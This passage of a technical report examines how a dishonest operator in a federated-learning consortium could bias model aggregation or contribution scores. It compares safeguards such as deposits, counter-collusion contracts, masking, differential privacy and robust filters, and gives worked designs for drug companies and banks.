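The contract guarantees that the payments follow from the scores, but not that the scores were computed honestly. Suppose the pool is €100,000, $\gamma$ is 1, and honest scoring would give A, B, C and D scores of 2, 2, 3 and 3.

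| Scores A submits | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 3, 3 (honest) | €20,000 | €20,000 | €30,000 | €30,000 |
| 4, 4, 1, 1 | €40,000 | €40,000 | €10,000 | €10,000 |

The contract carries out either division without error. An auditor can recalculate the scores only if the rules name a public validation set or commit the operator to a fixed scoring procedure. Otherwise the auditor can confirm only that the payments match what A submitted.

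The penalties also apply only to participants, who lock deposits. The operator funds the rewards but locks no deposit, so it loses no money automatically when a replay fails. The four firms should require a deposit from A too, and make sure that forfeited deposits never go to A, which could otherwise earn money by reporting D's update as missing.

With 200 participants and 12 rounds, the contract used 829.7 million gas, 87% of it for reserving tickets and publishing identifiers. The models and updates took up 145 MiB in ordinary storage, and their identifiers took up 0.16 MiB. Balla and Lalis ran the test on a local blockchain and didn't convert the gas into money, because its price varies.

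In another test, up to half of 50 participants failed at random. Every round still finished, and accuracy changed by a few tenths of a percentage point at most. This is good for reliability, but it suggests that watching for a drop in overall accuracy would not reveal missing updates.

*SettleFL* (Liang, Hua and colleagues, 2026) guards against cheating by the operator, but only over rewards. The operator locks the reward money in advance, then signs and publishes a commitment to the reward table in every round. Participants check the table on their own computers. If one of them challenges it, the operator has to prove before a deadline that it follows correctly from the previous table. If the operator fails, it pays the challenger a penalty. The operator can instead attach a proof to every table, which avoids the wait for challenges. Settling 50 rounds cost about $4, and the system worked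 with up to 800 participants.

Liang and colleagues reduce their deterrence condition to the requirement that the penalty be larger than the fee for submitting a challenge. That gives participants a reason to complain, but it is weak evidence about the operator's motives because it leaves out what the operator gains by tampering. In their example, an honest operator earns 13 and a tampering one earns 6, so tampering would be more profitable if it brought the operator a gain of more than 7. They also leave contribution scores and collusion between the operator and participants out of scope.

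### Rewarding the partner that reports

B often knows about A's fraud because B helped commit it. *Betrayal, Distrust, and Rationality* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2017) describes smart contracts that use such knowledge. In the paper's setting, a customer pays two cloud companies to do the same calculation and compares the results, but the companies could pass this check by agreeing on the same false result.

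**The Prisoner's contract** makes each company lock a deposit. If the results differ, a trusted third party repeats the calculation. The cheat loses its deposit, and the honest company receives what remains of it after the third party's fee. Suppose, in thousands of euros, that each company gets 12 for work that costs it 10, the third party charges 30 and the deposit is 50. One company's profit is then:

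| | The other is honest | The other sends the false result |
|---|---|---|
| It is honest | 2 | 22 |
| It sends the false result | −50 | 12 |

The two companies would earn more by cheating together (12 each) than by both being honest (2 each). But as in the prisoner's dilemma, each does better by being honest, whatever the other does. If one company expects the other to cheat, it can betray its partner and earn 22. This works if the deposit exceeds the cost of the work plus the third party's fee, here 40.

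**The Colluder's contract** defeats this with side payments. The two companies sign it secretly, and each locks a second deposit, say 70, which it loses to the other if it doesn't send the false result. The company that proposed the fraud also pays a bribe of 5. It now earns 12 − 5 = 7 and its partner 12 + 5 = 17, both more than the 2 each would earn honestly. If the partner betrayed the plan, it would earn 22 but lose 70. A public blockchain can enforce this contract as easily as the customer's.

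**The Traitor's contract** makes the companies distrust each other again. The first company to report the fraud gives the customer the correct result in secret but still sends the false one openly, so it keeps its deposit in the secret contract. The customer compensates it for the deposit it loses in the Prisoner's contract. In the example, the partner earns 27 by reporting and 17 by staying loyal. The company that proposed the fraud loses 55, so it does better by never proposing it. A false report costs the reporter 30. According to Newcastle University's *Smart Counter-Collusion Contracts for Verifiable Cloud Computing (2/2)* (2017), running the contracts on Ethereum cost $0.01 to $0.40 per transaction in May 2017.

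The four firms could use such contracts if two of them, or two outside companies, each calculated the average. The calculation always gives the same result, as the contracts require, and an auditor with the log could be the third party.

But Dong and colleagues assume that no money comes from outside the contracts. If A and B did the calculation, each would also gain from the biased model in the market. B would not give up €2 million in sales to earn an extra €10,000 by reporting. To make reporting worthwhile, the deposit would have to exceed €2.04 million, the sum of the cost of the work, the third party's fee and the outside gain. If A and B have the same owner, no reward will make B report, because the owner would only be paying itself.

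For frauds outside the calculation, such as overstated data, the consortium can promise immunity and a share of the other firm's fine to the first firm that reports the fraud. A report would lead to an audit of the right records, so A would have to worry about B reporting it as well as about a random audit.

Wang, Ren and Song argue in *Smart Reputation-Based Counter-Collusion Contracts for Cloud Verification* that the deposits in these contracts become ineffective over many tasks, because the profits from collusion grow and the partners learn to trust each other. They add a reputation record that affects whether customers offer a company more work. They also let a company report a proposed fraud before it signs a secret contract, so it has no deposit to lose.

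Most earlier contracts also cover only two companies. Biçer and Küpçü (2026), in *Delegate*, point out that contracts for larger groups had not been proven secure against members that cooperate fully. They present a protocol that has such a proof and also stops one company from copying another's answer.

### Leaving the consortium

C and D can also punish A by leaving. Suppose A expects to earn €5 million from the consortium over the coming years, and discovery would end the consortium but leave A with its €2 million gain. A is then better off being honest if the chance of discovery is above 2/5, or 40%. At a 10% chance, the consortium would have to be worth more than €20 million to A.

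The threat is stronger if C and D leave together. In the earlier example, A and B had similar data and together gained 6 points of accuracy, no more than either alone, but 12 with C. A would therefore lose half of its benefit if C left. Kim and colleagues describe domino-style exits, in which one departure makes staying less attractive for the others. In their model, a small change in sanction strength can cause a large change in participation. Overly harsh sanctions also discourage harmless cooperation, so a consortium that repeatedly fines D for its unusual data could lose D instead of deterring A.

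But C and D also lose something by leaving. Huang, Dachille and Liu (2024), in *Coopetition in Heterogeneous Cross-Silo Federated Learning*, model an established company and a new competitor that can train together before they compete on price. The two cooperate only if the better model is worth more to them than the advantage it gives their competitor. A can use the same calculation to estimate how much bias its rivals will tolerate. If C's own model scores 80% and the honest joint model 87%, A could lower C's score by several points, and C might still prefer to stay.

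Leaving works best when participants can see the harm at once. Liang and colleagues assume that participants quit after losing a single reward, which they can see in the published table. A biased average is much harder to see, so C may stay for hundreds of rounds before it sees a reason to leave.

Damage to A's reputation can add to the penalty, provided A's other partners hear about the fraud. C and D may prefer a quiet settlement, especially if they still need A's data. The contract should therefore require the auditor to report every failed replay to all members, including any that join later.

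Neither penalty deters a firm that is planning to leave. After the last project, A has no future rounds to lose, but the biased model may bring it sales for years, so its deposit should stay locked for as long as the firms keep the logs.

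## Choosing safeguards when privacy, fairness and trust conflict

Fines work only if the firms can prove what A did, and some other safeguards hide the evidence. For example, masks keep C's update secret from A, but they also stop C from checking how a filter treated D's update. The four firms therefore can't simply adopt every safeguard.

### Secrecy against checking

With masking, the four firms can test only ten of the 16 groups needed for exact Shapley scores. The six they can't test are the pairs, which would show, for instance, that A's and B's data are interchangeable.

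Scores that work with masks give up some fairness. Everybody-Else, the score by Jaramillo Velez and colleagues that relies on the other firms' reports, does not guarantee that a participant who adds nothing gets nothing. Suppose firms A and B each add 6 points of accuracy, and A has registered a shell company that adds none. The formula gives A and B 4.5 points each and the shell company 3, a quarter of the reward.

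Filters raise the same problem. *PRoVeFL* compares 16 earlier schemes and reports that only two provide privacy, protection against malicious updates and verifiability when both servers and participants may be dishonest. One of those two doesn't let participants verify that the servers enforced the filter. Lesaignoux and colleagues publicly prove that the whole filter was applied, but they deliberately chose not to hide the updates from the operator.

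Their public log also shows who submitted an update in each round, though not what the update contained. A drug company may want to keep even its participation secret. *FedPoP* (2025) describes how a participant can prove to a third party that it took part, without a public ledger and without revealing any participant's identity. Such a proof is enough for outsiders, but C needs names to notice that D is missing. The four firms should keep a signed log among themselves and publish nothing from it.

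### Noise that can hide a bias

Masks don't protect the people in the data once the firms release the finished model, because the model itself can reveal information about them. Differential privacy limits this leak by adding random noise. A training procedure $M$ has this property if, for any two datasets $X$ and $X'$ that differ in one person's data and any set of results $V$,

$$P(M(X) \in V) \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P(M(X') \in V) + \delta$$

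With $\varepsilon = 1$, including a person's data makes any result at most about 2.7 times as likely, apart from the small allowance $\delta$. In central differential privacy, the server adds noise after averaging, so the participants must trust it. In local differential privacy, each participant adds noise before sending its update, and the total contains much more noise.

Yıldırım and colleagues compared two ways of adding noise when training on handwritten characters. Adding noise in every round gave a test loss (a measure of error) of 2.37. Training on encrypted updates and adding noise only to the final model gave a test loss of 1.09. It also lowered their estimate of $\varepsilon$ from 7.26 to 4.32, which indicates stronger privacy.

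Noise also gives a dishonest operator an excuse. Suppose A adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.6 to the average. If it announces 1.1 and the replay gives 0.5, A can blame the noise, since honest noise would raise the average by at least 0.6 in 16% of rounds. If A did this for 25 rounds, the average deviation would be five standard errors from zero and the others would notice, but they would not have this evidence if A did it only in the last round.

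The firms can instead add noise to their own updates before masking them. The sum check then works exactly, because the noise is already part of the numbers they submit. But to get the same noise in the average, each firm must add noise with a standard deviation of 1.2, so B could pass off its 4.4 as an honest +2 plus an unusually large noise draw.

### CafCor

*Towards Trustworthy Federated Learning with Untrusted Participants* (Allouah, Guerraoui and Stephan, 2025) presents CafCor, which combines privacy with a filter and does not require participants to trust the server with their exact updates. As in secure aggregation, each pair of participants shares a secret seed and uses it to generate random noise that cancels in the total. Each participant also adds independent noise. Unlike ordinary masks, this noise is limited in size, so the server can still compare the updates.

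The server's filter starts by weighting all updates equally and finds the direction in which they differ most. It reduces the weights of the updates that contribute most to this difference, then repeats these steps. Finally, it uses the weighted average from the pass in which the updates had the smallest spread.

The seeds greatly reduce the noise needed. In theory, for $n$ participants, $f$ of them malicious, and a model with $d$ parameters, the error due to noise grows with $d/(n\varepsilon^2)$ for local differential privacy, $d/(n^2\varepsilon^2)$ for central, and $(f+1)d/(n^2\varepsilon^2)$ for CafCor. Ignoring constants and logarithms, this gives the following error relative to the central version:

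| | 100 participants, 5 malicious | 12 participants, 2 malicious | 4 participants, 1 malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| CafCor | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Local | 100 | 12 | 4 |

The advantage is therefore much smaller in a consortium than in a large network.

Allouah and colleagues tested CafCor with 100 participants on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. When five malicious participants kept their seeds secret from the server, CafCor reached 83% and 72% accuracy, the same as central differential privacy with no attackers. When the five gave their seeds to the server, accuracy fell by 8% on MNIST and hardly at all on Fashion-MNIST. With ten colluding participants the loss was larger, but CafCor still did far better than local differential privacy, which reached only about 30% at best.

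The honest participants in this comparison had similar data, which firms in a consortium often don't. The privacy guarantee was also weak, since even at the lowest value in the comparison, $\varepsilon = 26.4$, the factor $e^{\varepsilon}$ is about 290 billion.

CafCor assumes that fewer than half of the participants are malicious and that the server follows the protocol, though malicious participants may collude with it to learn the others' data. CafCor doesn't verify the server's calculation, so A could skip the filter or announce 1.1. If A and B were both dishonest, half of the four firms would be malicious, which would also break the first assumption.

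The firms could fix part of this themselves by exchanging their noisy messages and each rerunning the filter. The privacy guarantee allows this because it covers everything the participants send, even if the server colludes with some of them. Allouah and colleagues didn't test this approach, and it would work poorly with dropouts, because the noise a missing firm shares with the others would no longer cancel.

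### Protection against unusual updates

A filter must reject some unusual updates to be useful, but rejecting all of them would exclude D. The problem is worse if the consortium deliberately gives more influence to participants that the model serves badly. *FUSE* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies a method in which each participant multiplies its update by its current error. An honest participant with an error of 3 and an update of 1 sends 3, the same value as an attacker with an error of 1 that triples an update of 1.

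To tell them apart, Sun and colleagues have the server check whether an update looks like a plausible mixture of the classes in a small trusted dataset. Their filter rejected at most 9.7% of the honest updates from participants with high errors. But if A ran the server, it could choose the trusted data to suit itself, as with FLTrust.

D can't tell from its size whether a filter will put it at a disadvantage. In *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, the median gave the smallest of four hospitals, with 30 patients, about half of an equal share of the influence on a heart disease model. In a skin cancer project, the same rule cut the influence of the largest of six centres to about half of an equal share. The firms can find out how a filter will affect them only through trial runs.

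### Three ideas of a fair share

The firms can be weighted equally, which gives each firm the same influence, or by data size, which gives each example the same influence. They can also be rewarded by contribution, meaning how much each firm improved the model. If the four firms hold 600, 200, 100 and 100 examples, the average is 0.5 with equal weights and 1.4 with weights by size. This difference of 0.9 is larger than the 0.6 that A gained by secretly changing the weights, so the firms should spend at least as much effort on choosing the rule as on enforcing it.

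Test results can't settle whether it is fairer to weight hospitals equally or by data size. In the heart disease project, changing from equal weights to weights based on data size raised average accuracy from 70.9% to 74.3%, but accuracy at the worst-served hospital fell from 66.6% to 63.0%. In the skin cancer project, the same change raised both figures by about five points.

Large contributors may object to both rules, because everyone receives the same model and, as in MELLODDY, those with the least data often gain the most. Even so, the consortia that Kuo and colleagues heard about rarely calculate contribution scores and mostly avoid the problem by requiring roughly equal contributions.

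It helps to settle the weights and the payments separately. The firms can choose the weights that produce the best model for all of them, subject to a minimum accuracy for the worst-served firm, and pay large contributors.

### What each safeguard catches

In the table, ● means that a safeguard prevents or exposes the bias, ◐ that it does so partly, and ○ that it does neither. The first symbol in each pair is for an operator acting alone, and the second is for one that colludes with a participant.

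| Form of bias | Neutral host | Protected hardware | Several servers | Commit-ments | Sum checks | Filter proofs | Outcome tests | Audits and fines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secretly changed weights | ●○ | ●● | ●○ | ○○ | ●● | ●● | ◐◐ | ●● |
| Overstated data | ○○ | ○○ | ○○ | ○○ | ○○ | ○○ | ◐◐ | ◐◐ |
| Omitted update | ●○ | ◐◐ | ◐◐ | ◐◐ | ○○ | ◐◐ | ◐◐ | ◐◐ |
| Invented participant | ◐○ | ○○ | ○○ | ◐◐ | ○○ | ○○ | ◐◐ | ●◐ |
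| Update shaped to order | ◐○ | ◐◐ | ◐◐ | ◐◐ | ○○ | ◐◐ | ◐◐ | ●● |
| Falsified filter | ●○ | ●● | ○○ | ◐◐ | ○○ | ●● | ◐◐ | ●● |
| Agreed filter that suits one firm | ○○ | ○○ | ○○ | ○○ | ○○ | ○○ | ◐◐ | ○○ |
| Unequal or late copies | ●○ | ◐◐ | ◐○ | ◐◐ | ◐◐ | ◐◐ | ◐◐ | ●◐ |
| Skewed contribution scores | ◐○ | ◐◐ | ○○ | ◐◐ | ○○ | ○○ | ○○ | ●◐ |

These marks are judgements based on the evidence in the earlier sections, and they assume careful versions of each safeguard:

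- The protected hardware stands in a neutral data centre.
- Two outside companies run the servers, using Zhou's scheme. With *PRoVeFL*, a single honest server would be enough to expose changed weights and a falsified filter, even if a participant colludes.
- Commitments include signed lists and receipts, and rounds can go ahead without a missing firm. If every firm has to deliver, the commitments expose any omission.
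- The sum check has no secret that all participants share, and the filter proofs include input proofs.
- Outcome tests compare accuracy and copies of the model. They get ◐ so often because they can reveal a gap but not its cause.
- Fines detect nothing, so the last column assumes an honest auditor with complete logs.

Some hardware designs would score lower. *Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting* (2025) uses participants as auditors and states that a malicious server might select only corrupted ones.

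### Four drug companies, training monthly

Drug companies A, B, C and D train a model with 20 million parameters once a month. A hosts the server, and B is A's partner.

Firm A can keep the server, but the other three shouldn't rely on its totals. All four firms mask their updates, send the masked messages to each other and recalculate the total. Each firm downloads about 240 MB a month to do this. Protected hardware would add little, because A's machine handles only masked messages.

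Every round waits for all four firms, which prevents A from leaving out D. A few days' delay hardly matters in monthly training. Every firm also adds the logged average to its own copy of the model, so A can't send a false model.

If the firms' datasets are similar in size, they use equal weights, which makes it pointless to overstate how much data they have. They don't filter updates because, according to *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, no robust rule is valid if two of four participants are dishonest, and Krum needs at least five participants to withstand even one dishonest participant. Instead, each firm commits to its update and proves that the update is within an agreed size limit. If this takes about as long as the input proof of Lesaignoux and colleagues, each firm needs roughly ten hours of computing a year. The sum of the commitments would also reveal whether a firm's masked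 message differs from the update it committed to.

They add no noise during training. If they license the model to others, they add it to the licensed copy.

A and B can still work out the sum of C's and D's updates and exaggerate their own updates up to the limit. An auditor should therefore repeat every firm's training for the last round and one random earlier round a year, and each firm should lock up a deposit.

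### Twelve banks, training daily

Twelve banks train a fraud model with a million parameters every day, and each bank misses 10% of the rounds. If the failures are independent, all twelve take part on only 28% of days. The rule that suits the drug companies, which requires every participant to take part, would therefore stop most rounds.

The banks decide to hire a neutral host. A bank running the server would have a motive to leave out a rival, and it could blame the omission on the frequent dropouts.

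A round needs at least nine of the twelve banks. With that minimum, rounds would fail on about nine days a year, and the masks would still protect the honest banks if up to five banks were dishonest. With a minimum of eight, rounds would fail on only one or two days a year, but the masks would tolerate only three dishonest banks.

The banks commit to their updates and sign the list before they send anything else. This order is especially important when participants send a single message and then disconnect. *OPA* (2024) describes such a protocol and warns that a malicious server can drop participants after seeing the honest inputs.

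A bank with 10% dropouts misses three of 30 rounds on average, and nine or more about 0.2% of the time. Investigating any bank that misses nine rounds would therefore produce one false alarm every three or four years across the consortium. The host could still leave out a bank about five times a month without triggering an investigation, so each bank also needs signed receipts and a second route for its messages.

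Daily rounds are too frequent for manual checks, so software at every bank checks the sum and rejects the model if the check fails. The banks can use the same size limit and commitments as the drug companies. For a model with a million parameters, the input proof takes a bank less than three minutes.

Banks differ a lot in size, so equal weights would waste data. The banks should weight by audited data size but cap any bank's share at, say, 25%. If they later want a robust rule, they should count each bank equally when selecting updates and apply the weights afterwards. *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* found that using the weights inside the rule increased the damage the largest participant could do by a factor of 1.6 to 2.2, even when that participant held only 29% of the data.

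The banks should add noise only to versions they release outside the consortium, and release those rarely. The privacy losses add up, so 365 daily releases with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ each would total 36.5, while 12 monthly ones would total 1.2.

### The order in which to add safeguards

The cheapest safeguards come first, and each step provides something that later ones need:

1. Agree on the rule, the weights, access to logs, audits and the right to leave.
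2. Choose the operator and check the identity and ownership of every member.
3. Mask the updates and give everyone the same starting model.
4. Log commitments and signed lists, with receipts. Without a complete list, the sum check misses omissions.
5. Check the sum in every round.
6. Limit the size of updates and audit the data behind the weights.
7. Test the model on secret cases, with the number of tests and the alarm limit fixed in advance.
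8. Lock deposits and set fines for violations that the earlier steps can prove.
9. Add a filter, proofs for it or protected hardware only if a specific threat remains.

A project with little money at stake and an operator that has no use for the model could stop after step 5.

### When to decline

C should not join a project with only A and B if it suspects they are partners. They could subtract their own updates from any total to get C's, so masking would not protect C's update.

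C should also decline if A refuses to let the others recalculate the sum or keep a copy of the logs, or if A can change the rule by itself. There is also little point in joining if one firm dominates the result. In the skin cancer project, the largest centre held 53.4% of the images, so a median weighted by data size equalled its update. The other five centres lost at most 0.7 points by leaving.

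However, staying out can mean a less accurate model. In the heart disease project, a hospital that left lost up to 34.4 points of accuracy on its own patients. Before it refuses to join, C should compare its own model with one from a short trial, then estimate how much of the gain would remain if A used every form of bias that the agreed safeguards miss. If C would still do better than alone, it has to weigh that benefit against the lead A might get.

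A cautious firm can also propose a single training round, in which the firms train separately and merge their models once. Some researchers whom Kuo and colleagues interviewed favour this because, if a firm leaves, the others can subtract its model without retraining from scratch.
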